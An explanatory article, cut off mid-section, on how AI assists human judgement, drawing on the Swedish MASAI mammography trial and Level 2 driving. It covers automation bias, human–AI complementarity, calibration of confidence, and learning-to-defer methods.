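# AI that supports human perception and decisions, and how it can convey its confidence

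## What it means for AI to support human perception and judgement

AI that supports human perception and judgement is software that helps a person notice something or choose between options while the person still takes part in the decision. Researchers often call this augmentation. Examples include a program that circles a suspicious spot on an X-ray and a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. In full automation, the machine does the job and nobody checks each result. How well augmentation works depends on the software's accuracy and on what the person does with its output. A correct warning doesn't help a driver who ignores it, and a radiologist who believes a false one can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

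### A mammogram and a motorway

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray), because the second catches some cancers the first missed. Lång, Larsson and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis that put the gain at 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a different procedure, tested on about 53,000 women in the Swedish MASAI trial.

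After a radiographer takes two views of each breast, a program named Transpara searches the images for suspicious calcifications and lumps and gives each one a score of up to 98. The highest of these determines a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. The radiologist can see the examination score from the start, but she first reads the images with the program's marks hidden. She then switches on the marks, which appear only on examinations scoring 8 or more, and looks again. After that she can clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or send a hard case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. In one case that Hernström and colleagues illustrate, the program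 had circled a small spiky mass and scored it 84. The woman was recalled, and tests found an invasive cancer 5 mm across that had not reached her lymph nodes. A single image cannot show whether the radiologists would have recalled her without the mark.

A driver on a motorway switches on a system that steers and controls speed. A camera detects the lane lines, radar measures the gap to the car ahead, and software operates the wheel, accelerator and brakes. She doesn't have to steer, but she has to watch the road as closely as if she did. After an hour without problems, she reaches roadworks where the old lane lines run alongside new ones, and the software follows the old ones towards a barrier. If she is watching, she can take the wheel and correct the car's course in a second or two. Many such cars have a sensor in the steering wheel, or a camera facing the driver, and sound a warning when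 she appears to have stopped paying attention.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The car in this example is at Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed but the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3 the system also watches the road, within conditions that the manufacturer specifies, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may then look away, but has to take over when the car signals. The two levels can feel much the same from the driver's seat, but a Level 2 driver has to notice for herself that something has gone wrong.

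### Help with perceiving, deciding and acting

AI can help a person perceive, help them decide, or act while they supervise, and the person's job is different in each case. A circle around a mass on a scan helps a radiologist perceive, but she still has to judge whether what is inside it matters. A chime when the car drifts over a lane line also helps a person perceive. A suggested diagnosis helps a doctor decide, and she has to weigh it against her own. Lane centring (automatic steering that holds the car in the middle of its lane) acts, and the driver has to catch a mistake that is already under way.

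Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) pointed out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away. The driver of a car that steers itself, for example, has to watch instead of steer, which may or may not be easier. The paper's model divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each of these stages partly or completely.

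These kinds of support can overlap. In the Swedish trial the marks supported perception, but the software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest scores. Radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and that instruction brought the flag close to a decision. The distinction still matters because good results with one kind of support may not carry over to another. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats perceptual tasks separately from open-ended diagnosis and finds the strongest evidence of benefit for perceptual tasks, in breast screening and colonoscopy.

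### Common arrangements

The same software can be used at different points in the work. As a second reader, it replaces one of two people who judge a case independently. The trade outlet AuntMinnie reported on a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The software can also be a third reader alongside both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which the radiologists could not see the AI's results. Any examination above a set score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had picked it out, so the AI could add cases to the discussion but not remove them.

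A detection aid marks places on the image, and the radiologist makes the final judgement. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* covers a screening programme in which radiologists could see the AI's findings while they read. In the Swedish trial, radiologists could not see the marks until the end of the reading. The order probably matters, because a radiologist who has already formed a view can compare it with the marks.

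Triage means using the AI's score to decide how much human attention a case gets. It takes effect before anyone has looked at the image. When an examination scores 3, for example, the second radiologist never opens it. In the Swedish trial, which combined triage with detection marks, radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, but the result doesn't show how much each part contributed.

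An alert system signals only when a measurement crosses a threshold, as a lane-departure warning does. An advisory system offers an answer or a recommendation, sometimes with reasons. In supervised automation, the machine acts continuously and a person steps in when needed; the standard example is Level 2 driving.

### Measuring whether the help helps

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test catches, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for the AI-supported procedure in MASAI. At those rates, screening would find about 805 of 1,000 women with cancer. The other 195 would have interval cancers, which are diagnosed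 between two screening rounds, after a screening that found nothing. Of 1,000 women without cancer, screening would clear 985 and recall 15 unnecessarily. Because so few of the women screened have cancer, most recalls are still false alarms. In the figures that Hernström and colleagues give for AI-supported screening, 338 of 1,110 recalls, or about three in ten, led to a cancer diagnosis.

These numbers describe a whole procedure. Finding out what the AI adds for the person using it requires comparing the pair with the person alone and with the AI alone. Uplift means that the person does better with the AI than without it. Complementarity is a harder test, because the pair must do better than either the person or the AI alone.

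Suppose a doctor has 100 yes-or-no cases to judge. Alone she gets 70 right, and the AI alone gets 90 right. (The numbers are invented.) When she works with the AI's advice in front of her, this happens:

| | She follows the advice | She overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (90 cases) | 81 right | 9 wrong |
| AI is wrong (10 cases) | 6 wrong | 4 right |

Together they get 85 right. That is an uplift of 15 cases over her working alone, which would look like a success in a study that made only that comparison. But the AI alone would get 90 right, so there is no complementarity. She corrects four of its mistakes but changes nine of its correct answers to wrong ones. The pair would beat this AI only if she corrected more answers than she made wrong.

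The table also shows three kinds of reliance. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which she did in 85 cases. The six cases in which she followed wrong advice are overreliance, and the nine in which she rejected correct advice are underreliance. If she trusted the AI more, she would reject less correct advice but probably follow more wrong advice. Trusting it less would have the opposite effect, so she needs some way to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

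Confidence is the probability that an AI or a person gives to their own answer being right. They can express it as a number, a word such as "probably" or a signal such as an amber light. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the accuracy of the answers. Of 50 answers given at 80% confidence, 40 should be right. If only 30 are right, the AI is overconfident, and a doctor who takes the figure at face value will follow the AI's answers too often.

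A number on a screen may not be a report of confidence. Hernström and colleagues describe Transpara as "calibrated", but they mean that about a tenth of examinations fall on each score from 1 to 10. The score ranks examinations by risk and is not a probability. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Even if all of those cancers had been in the top tenth, only about 6% of examinations scoring 10 would have led to a detected cancer. A reader who took a score of 10 to mean that cancer was nearly certain would be badly wrong, and the same caution applies to the 84 beside the small spiky mass.

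Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, as when a driver follows her satnav past a "road closed" sign. It is one cause of overreliance, but people also follow wrong advice when they have no contrary evidence. The bias can also occur when the software flags nothing. A radiologist may pass over a faint shadow that she would otherwise have examined, because the software did not mark it. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called overreliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to both biased decisions and failures of monitoring.

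### Where the ideas came from

The hope that computers would extend human thought goes back to a time when using one meant writing out the whole problem in advance and waiting for an answer. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted person and machine to work on a problem together as it took shape. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He proposed that people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results while machines did the routine work in between. He claimed that the pair would do much better than a person alone, an improvement now called uplift. He did not claim that the pair would always beat the machine, and he thought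 it quite possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most things. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave the field its vocabulary. He imagined an architect whose computer works out that one window of a planned house will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods. On that view, the same mammography software with a different reading procedure is a different system and needs testing again.

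Licklider had already noticed systems in which the people were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people do that job badly, using the example of process plant operators who watch an automatic controller and take over when it fails. Citing earlier studies of vigilance, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so the operator is out of practice just when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in up to half an hour early to get a feel for the plant's current state, but an operator who has to step in suddenly acts on minimum information. And if the company installed the computer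 because it decides better than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging whether its decisions are good. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She recommended, among other things, that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. Nearly all of this applies to the Level 2 driver, and in *Automation and Human Factors*, the World Road Association (PIARC) cites her paper and warns designers against automating so much that the user gets bored. But Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and only measurement can show how large these effects are in a modern car.

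### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. For example, one can prove that if an AI already makes the best use of its information, a person with no additional information cannot improve on it. But a proof cannot establish whether a particular radiologist has information that the software lacks, which is an empirical question.

Testing the AI alone takes few resources and can be done on a very large scale. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tested Transpara on mammograms from a screening programme in which 22 radiologists had read the images. Such a test measures the software's own sensitivity and specificity, but it cannot show how a radiologist would have responded to the software's marks, because none of the radiologists saw them.

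In laboratory experiments, researchers can show the AI's confidence to one group of people and withhold it from another. If the groups then differ, the display is the likely cause. But the conditions are less realistic, because volunteers often have little at stake and the cases often include far more cancers, or far more bad advice, than people would see in a normal day's work. Driving simulators have a similar trade-off. Researchers can stage a failure that would be too dangerous on a road and time the driver's reaction precisely, but the driver knows that she cannot get hurt, and an afternoon's session cannot reproduce the habits she would form over months in which the system never failed.

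A randomised trial tests the arrangement in real work and on outcomes that matter to patients. In MASAI, a computer randomly assigned each woman's examination to one of the two procedures, and the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. They knew which group it was because they could see whether they had AI marks to look at. A trial's results also may not hold in other settings. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert noted that MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience.

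Records of routine use can cover far more cases than a trial, including rare events such as fatal crashes. But in routine use, nobody assigns the AI at random. Drivers mostly switch on lane centring on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway, so a low crash rate with the system on may be due to the road rather than the system.

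## Theory: when a person and an AI together do better than either alone

A person and an AI can together beat the better of the two only by choosing well when they disagree, since when they agree there is only one answer to choose. In an invented example, they judge 100 yes-or-no cases. The person gets 80 right, the AI gets 85 right, and there are 5 cases that both get wrong. Only the person is wrong on 15 cases and only the AI is wrong on 10, so they disagree on 25. They agree on the other 75 and are right on 70 of those.

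The team's score is therefore 70 plus the number of the 25 disagreements it settles correctly. Someone who always sides with the AI settles 15 of them correctly, or 60%, and scores 85, the same as the AI. To beat the AI, the team has to pick the right side in more than 60% of the disagreements. Tossing a coin would give a score of about 82 or 83, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI. A team that always picked the right side would score 95, the highest score possible.

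How much a person and an AI gain by working together depends heavily on how many errors they share. In the table below, the person always gets 80 right and the AI 85, and only the number of shared errors changes.

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Share the team must exceed to beat the AI | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 20 | 57% | 100 |
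| 5 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 95 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 90 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | impossible | 85 |

In the bottom row, the person makes every error the AI makes, so the AI is right whenever they disagree. No way of choosing between their answers can be more accurate than the AI alone.

People can achieve uplift just by following a more accurate AI every time, without choosing between its answers and their own. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies found uplift mainly because the AI was more accurate than people working alone. Complementarity, however, requires some clue about who is right when the person and the AI disagree, and the obvious clue is how confident each of them is.

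### Combining the confidence of a person and a machine

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much confidence helps when a statistical model combines people's answers with an AI's. They asked 145 people to sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and to rate their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same 4,800 images and gave a probability for every category. People and networks often failed on different images. For some images, all six people who saw the image named it correctly and with high confidence, but at most one of the five networks got it right. Other images showed the opposite pattern.

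The statistical model assumes that each classifier, human or machine, has a hidden score for every category on every image. The right category tends to get a higher score than the others, and the size of the gap measures how good the classifier is. A network's probabilities give more detailed information about its scores than a person's rating gives about theirs. The model also estimates how strongly the two classifiers' scores are correlated. After learning these quantities from images with known answers, it calculates the most probable category for a new image from what both classifiers reported.

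The correlation between the scores determines how much a second opinion adds. In the paper's formula, the combined signal of two equally good classifiers with correlation ρ is √(2/(1+ρ)) times as strong as either signal alone. At a correlation of 1, the second opinion adds nothing. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. The formula gives a gain in signal strength of 8% at a correlation of 0.7 and 20% at 0.4. A network can therefore be a better partner for a person than an equally good second person. In the experiment, this sometimes held even when the network was less accurate than the person.

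The mixed pair came out ahead only within a fairly narrow band, where person and network performed at similar levels. AlexNet, the weakest network, did not always add more than a second person did. Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in their own sense, for a mixed pair that beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. In their model, that is harder than beating the better member alone. Their formula implies that a combiner who knows both abilities and the correlation never does worse than the better of the two, and nearly always does better.

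Confidence contributed a good deal to the result. On the noisiest images, the mixed pairs got 63.6% right when the model used only the category each member had chosen. They got 74.8% right when it also used both members' confidence and a correction for the categories each tended to mix up. Removing the person's confidence from the full version lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and removing the network's lowered it by nearly five. This difference may be partly because the networks produced 16 probabilities per image, while the people gave one rating on a three-point scale.

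But in this experiment, a statistical model combined the person's answer with a network's, so nobody had to decide how to use the network's answer. The model had been trained on images for which it had both answers and the truth. A doctor who reads "80%" on a screen usually has no such record to go by.

### Why calibration is not enough

Good confidence reports can't be counted on to make up for the missing record, even though *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* puts calibration first among its conditions for complementarity. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that even if the doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated, it isn't safe to go with whichever is more confident or to average their probabilities.

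Peng and colleagues consider two or more agents, people or machines, who judge yes-or-no cases in which every error counts the same. Each agent states a perfectly calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and a fixed rule turns these probabilities into a single yes or no. The rule has no other information about the case and no record of how the agents have done together. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *worst* agent in every possible set of cases. They show that a rule can meet even this weak standard only by following the same agent every time, with an exception for cases where another agent is completely certain.

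The proof contains a recipe for building a set of cases that defeats any other rule. Here is a small one made with that recipe, in which a doctor and an AI judge 34 scans:

| Scans | True answer | Doctor's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | yes | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | yes | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | no | 80% | 40% | 60% |
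| 2 | yes | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | yes | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The doctor is perfectly calibrated. Two of the five scans she rates at 40% are positive, as are twelve of the fifteen she rates at 80% and all fourteen she rates at 100%. The AI's figures work out the same way. If each answers "yes" above 50% and "no" below it, each gets 29 of the 34 scans right. Averaging their figures gives "yes" for every scan, including the six negative ones, so it gets only 28 right. Following whoever is further from 50% also gets 28, so both rules do worse than either the doctor or the AI alone.

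The problem arises on scans where the doctor and the AI disagree, one giving 40% and the other 80%. The AI gives 80% to fifteen scans, and the true answer is "yes" for twelve of them, so the figure is accurate overall. But the doctor gives 40% to three of those fifteen, and the true answer for all three is "no". Estimates can be calibrated across all the cases given a certain number and still be badly wrong in those where the other party disagrees.

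The same table also shows how to do better. Someone with a record of past cases would know that 40% from one and 80% from the other always means "no", and could get all 34 scans right. The two sets of numbers contained enough information, but the averaging rule ignored how they fit together. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which other ways of pooling judgements succeed. One is independence, as when jurors reach their verdicts separately. The other is learning from data on how the agents' predictions, taken together, relate to the outcomes. A doctor and an AI looking at the same image can't be assumed to err independently, so pooling their judgements well depends on learning from such data.

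Even without data, it is safe for one party to make the decisions and the other to override them only when it is completely certain, meaning that its calibrated probability is exactly 0 or 100%. For instance, a doctor might write all the prescriptions while software blocks only doses that no patient could survive. A stated 95% isn't enough, because it could be far off specifically in the cases where the two disagree.

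This worst-case theorem shows that any other rule fails on some possible set of cases, but not how common such sets are in hospitals or elsewhere. It also depends on counting errors. If the score is instead the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, averaging the two agents' probabilities never does worse than the worse agent. Still, Peng and colleagues point out that most studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no complementarity, and the theorem offers a reason other than human bias.

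### When nobody knows how good the AI is

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers what a person can sensibly do without the records of past performance that could solve the problem. In its example, a scientist asks a language model to forecast the results of experiments. She can easily collect a thousand of its forecasts and compare them with her own, but she would have to run the experiments to learn which forecasts were right.

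In the basic model, θ (theta) is the true result, φH is the scientist's forecast and φAI is the AI's. Each forecast is a noisy measurement of the truth, with normally distributed errors that may be correlated between the two. The scientist wants a small mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between forecast and truth. She knows how good her own forecasts are, how much the AI's forecasts vary, and how closely the two sets of forecasts move together. She doesn't know the covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, which measures how far they rise and fall together. She assumes only that it is at least some minimum, δ (delta).

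She is looking for a rule that makes some use of the AI and never does worse, on average, than her own forecast, whichever of the possible AIs she is dealing with. Byun and Wilder show that she need only consider simple weighted sums: her own forecast plus b times the AI's, with everything measured from an average of zero. Adding the AI's forecast changes her mean squared error by

b² · Var(φAI) − 2b · Cov(θ − φH, φAI)

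where Var stands for variance and Cov for covariance. The term with b² is the cost of letting in the AI's variation. The other term is a benefit if the AI tends to forecast high when she has forecast too low, because θ − φH is the amount by which her forecast falls short. With a small enough weight the cost becomes negligible, so everything depends on whether that covariance is positive or negative.

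If she knew the covariance, she could improve her forecasts with any AI for which it wasn't zero, by adding a little of the AI's forecast if the covariance was positive and subtracting a little if it was negative. But she doesn't know it, and she has to choose one weight for all the AIs that fit what she knows. If the covariance could be positive for some of them and negative for others, any weight other than zero might make her forecasts worse, so she has to ignore the AI even though it may well hold useful information.

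To find out when she can be sure of the sign, Byun and Wilder split the covariance into two parts:

Cov(θ − φH, φAI) = Cov(θ, φAI) · Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) − Cov(φH, φAI|θ)

The ratio Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) is the share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise rather than a response to the truth. The last term is the covariance between her errors and the AI's. If γ (gamma) is the largest value that this error covariance could take, a safe positive weight exists exactly when

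γ < δ · Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH)

Suppose half the variation in her forecasts is noise, so the ratio is 0.5, and δ is 0.4. She is then guaranteed an improvement only if the error covariance stays below 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose also that the true results and the AI's forecasts both have a variance of 1, which makes her own mean squared error 0.5. If the error covariance is at most 0.1, the best safe weight is 0.1, which guarantees a reduction of (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01, from 0.50 to 0.49. If the errors don't covary, the guaranteed reduction is 0.04.

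The limit is lower for a better scientist. It drops from 0.2 to 0.04 if only a tenth of the variation in her forecasts is noise. So when the person's and the AI's errors tend to coincide, using the AI is justified only if the AI is strong or the person is weak. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation rather than complementarity. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any AI with a δ above zero is worth using. Byun and Wilder obtain similar results for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project, and for some errors that don't follow a normal distribution.

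Despite the paper's title, this condition guarantees only uplift, not complementarity. Failing it is therefore a bad sign, because she can't guarantee even uplift, the easier of the two, without knowing more. She may not need a guarantee, though. If she is fairly sure that the AI is good, she may reasonably accept a small risk of doing worse, and with results from even a few dozen experiments she could narrow down the covariance itself.

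Byun and Wilder then measured how much human and AI errors overlap in practice. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data series, the errors of experts and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.963. The correlation was 0.216 when people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effects in 43 social science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the models err differently from people. Telling the model to take a contrarian view lowered the correlation most among the prompts they tabulate, to 0.498 on ForecastBench and −0.338 on the survey experiments. The latter was the only negative correlation among twelve combinations of prompt and task. Even in that case, the best forecast based on human predictions alone had a mean squared error of 0.00524, and adding the AI reduced it only to 0.00490.

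The figure of 0.963 may be unreliable. The raw human forecasts on ForecastBench had a mean squared error of 0.514, but anyone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Experts rarely do that badly, so there may be something wrong with the data or the scoring. More generally, forecasts of yes-or-no events can have correlated errors because luck affects them equally. Two people who forecast 50% before every coin toss will have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has misunderstood anything. This problem affects the survey experiments less, and their figure of 0.216 is probably the better guide. It is still positive, which is the less favourable sign for the scientist.

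### Dividing the cases between them

A system can give each case to the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to get it right, instead of combining their answers to every case. Suppose that 60 of the 100 cases in the opening example are routine and 40 are unusual. The AI gets 57 of the routine cases and 28 of the unusual ones right, and the person gets 48 and 32, so their totals are still 85 and 80. If the AI answers the routine cases and the person answers the unusual ones, they get 57 + 32 = 89 right, more than either gets right alone. The person also has only 40 cases to judge. Deferral is a rule by which the AI hands a case to a person instead of answering it.

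The drawback is that nobody checks the other 60 cases, so those decisions are fully automated. The Swedish screening trial also used triage, but at least one radiologist read every examination.

The oldest deferral rule, which C. K. Chow studied in 1970 in work on classifiers that may decline to answer, does not depend on who receives the case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) summarises the rule as giving each referral a fixed penalty c and having the machine answer only if it is at least 1 − c confident. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a referral, the machine answers when it is at least 90% sure and refers every other case.

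Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the person who receives a referred case may be worse at deciding it than the machine. They imagined a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does poorly on tumours without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would refer any lesion that might be of this kind. If the doctor is even worse at spotting these tumours, the referral does harm, and the program should answer despite its low confidence. Similarly, if a judge tends to treat one group unfairly, a less biased program should refer fewer of that group's cases to the judge. Madras and colleagues called their alternative "learning to defer" and proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected error is the same for every case.

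Mozannar and Sontag state the best possible rule when all errors are equally serious. The AI should defer if, given what it can observe about the case, the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. An AI that is 70% sure should therefore keep a case that the expert would get right 60% of the time, even though Chow's rule with a referral penalty of 0.1 would refer it. If the AI is 92% sure but the expert would be right 97% of the time, it should defer. Any penalty for using the expert's time is subtracted from her probability, so with a penalty of 0.1 her 97% counts as 87%, and the AI keeps the case.

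To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the AI's possible answers. The training rewards the AI for giving the right answer and for choosing "defer" on cases that the expert got right. They prove that solving this training problem perfectly gives the best possible rule.

Training the AI together with the rule for deferring to an expert also lets the AI specialise. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a model too simple to handle all the cases, which fall into a larger and a smaller group. The expert judges the larger group perfectly. A model trained without regard to the expert is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. A model trained with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. It would be a poor classifier on its own, but the system makes fewer errors.

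This is all consistent with the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which concerns rules that use only the stated probabilities. A deferral system instead learns from past cases when the person and the AI each do well, so its gains depend on having those cases.

### Deferral on medical records

The best-known test of this idea in medicine is CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC learns when to accept an existing diagnostic AI's opinion and when to leave the case to clinicians. In a retrospective test on mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the programme's usual double reading without missing a larger share of cancers, and it would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

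In a retrospective test, the clinicians have already made their decisions, and the researchers work out what the result would have been if the system had passed on only some of the cases. This assumes that the clinicians would have made the same decisions under the new arrangement, but they might not. A radiologist who received only the cases that were difficult for the AI would see a different mix from the one in the records, and she would know why each case had reached her. She might look harder, or recall more women to be safe. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as "hypothetical". The result is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't show what would happen to women whose mammograms no radiologist had read.

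*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a smaller study, tested a system that grades liver scarring and passes cases to a radiologist when it rates its own answer as unreliable. It passed on 36 of 192 patients in the internal test set, and for 23 of them the final grade was then correct or closer to correct. In two external test sets it passed on 26 of 99 patients and 4 of 50, with improvements for 19 and 3. The combined system did about as well as, or slightly better than, the radiologists' reports or the AI alone. The share of patients referred varied from 8% to 26% across the test sets, so a hospital could not have relied on the internal figure to plan its radiologists' time.

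### What deferral needs to know about the expert

The comparison requires an estimate of how likely the expert is to be right on a particular kind of case. To make this estimate, the developer needs past cases that include both the expert's decision and the true answer, and such data are scarce. Madras and colleagues had trouble getting records of real decisions, so they simulated the human decision-makers in their experiments. Mozannar and Sontag used data from real people in one of their image tests, but simulated the experts for their chest X-rays.

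Breast screening shows why data on one individual are especially hard to collect. At the Swedish trial's rate of 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would see about 32 cancers. If she caught 80% of them, a year's record would be enough to estimate her true detection rate only to within about 14 percentage points either way. If the 32 cancers were divided by tumour type or breast density, each group would be too small to show which cancers she tends to miss. Some missed cancers are also discovered only later, when they are diagnosed between screenings as interval cancers.

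The usual way around this is to pool data from many experts. Madras and colleagues suggest doing so, arguing that people's decisions show common tendencies, and CoDoC compares the AI with a clinical workflow rather than with a named radiologist. Pooling gives far more data, but the system then decides when to defer based on an average expert, who may be quite unlike the one on duty. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces later work on this problem, including methods for choosing among several experts and for deferring to a whole population of them. An individual's accuracy can also change after the data are collected. If the AI takes all the routine cases, the expert gets less practice with them and may lose skill, as Bainbridge warned. An update to the AI changes its accuracy too, so the developer has to estimate the deferral rule again.

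### Exchanging estimates until they agree

In a deferral system, only one party judges each case. In another approach, the person and the AI take turns stating and revising their estimates until they agree. This approach goes back to a theorem the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two perfectly rational people start from the same beliefs, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence.

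The 34 scans from earlier show how exchanging estimates can help. The doctor gives 40% and the AI gives 80%. If the doctor knows how the AI behaves, she can reason that she gives 40% to two kinds of scan, and that the AI would have given 100% to the positive ones. This scan must therefore be negative, so she lowers her estimate to 0%. The AI can draw the same conclusion from her 40%. Both reach the right answer, whereas averaging their estimates would have given the wrong one.

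People are not perfectly rational, and they don't share all their starting beliefs with software. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2024) replaces Aumann's assumptions with a weaker one about calibration. Roughly, each party's estimates must be calibrated even among the cases in which the other party has just given a particular number. The doctor and the AI in the table lacked this property. When it holds, revising an estimate in response to a large disagreement reduces the average squared error. Since that error can't fall below zero, large disagreements can't go on for many rounds. The final estimates are also at least about as accurate, by the same measure, as those each party began with.

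Meeting the condition doesn't require perfect rationality, but it is still hard for a doctor. She would need enough experience to know what the AI's 80% means when it follows her own estimate of 40%, rather than what it means in general. An AI can learn its side of this from a log of past conversations, if the true answers eventually become known.

A person and an AI can also agree without having pooled everything they know. Suppose a drug harms patients who carry exactly one of two genes, and is safe for those who carry both or neither. Half of all patients carry each gene, independently of the other. The doctor has the test result for one gene and the AI has the result for the other. Each puts the risk of harm at 50%, so they agree at once and the exchange stops. If they had shared the test results instead of only their risk estimates, they would have known for certain whether the drug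 would harm the patient.

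## Theory: what makes a confidence report useful

Confidence reports are usually judged by their calibration, but calibration is not enough to make them useful. The doctor and the AI that judged the 34 scans were both perfectly calibrated, yet averaging their probabilities led to more errors than following either one. A report also has to distinguish between cases and fit with what its user already believes, and its value depends on the decision the user faces.

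### Measuring calibration

Suppose an AI gives each patient a probability of having a disease. It is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability b that it uses,

P(the patient has the disease | the AI gives b) = b

where the bar means "given that". The AI's number expresses confidence in either answer, since a 30% probability of disease is 70% confidence in "no disease". The table shows invented forecasts for 100 patients.

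| AI's probability | Patients | Patients with the disease | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 points |
| 50% | 25 | 10 | 40% | 10 points |
| 80% | 25 | 15 | 60% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated AI produces points on the diagonal. Here the first point lies on the diagonal and the other two lie below it, because the AI overstates the higher risks. Most real systems give many different probabilities, so *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) groups them into intervals of equal width and compares average confidence with accuracy in each interval.

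Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. For this table it is 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 7.5 percentage points, or 0.075. Small groups make the figure unreliable. If the true risk in the middle group were exactly 50%, chance alone would produce 10 or fewer sick patients out of 25 about one time in five. ECE counts every gap as positive, so chance gaps don't cancel out and a small test tends to make an AI look worse calibrated than it is.

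The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A sick patient to whom the AI gave 80% adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and a healthy patient with the same forecast adds 0.8² = 0.64. The three groups add 4.5, 6.25 and 7, so the score is 17.75/100, or about 0.178. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives squared error as an example of a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating her true belief. Someone who believes the risk is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 if she says 60%, but 0.28 if she says 80%.

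### An AI that is calibrated and useless

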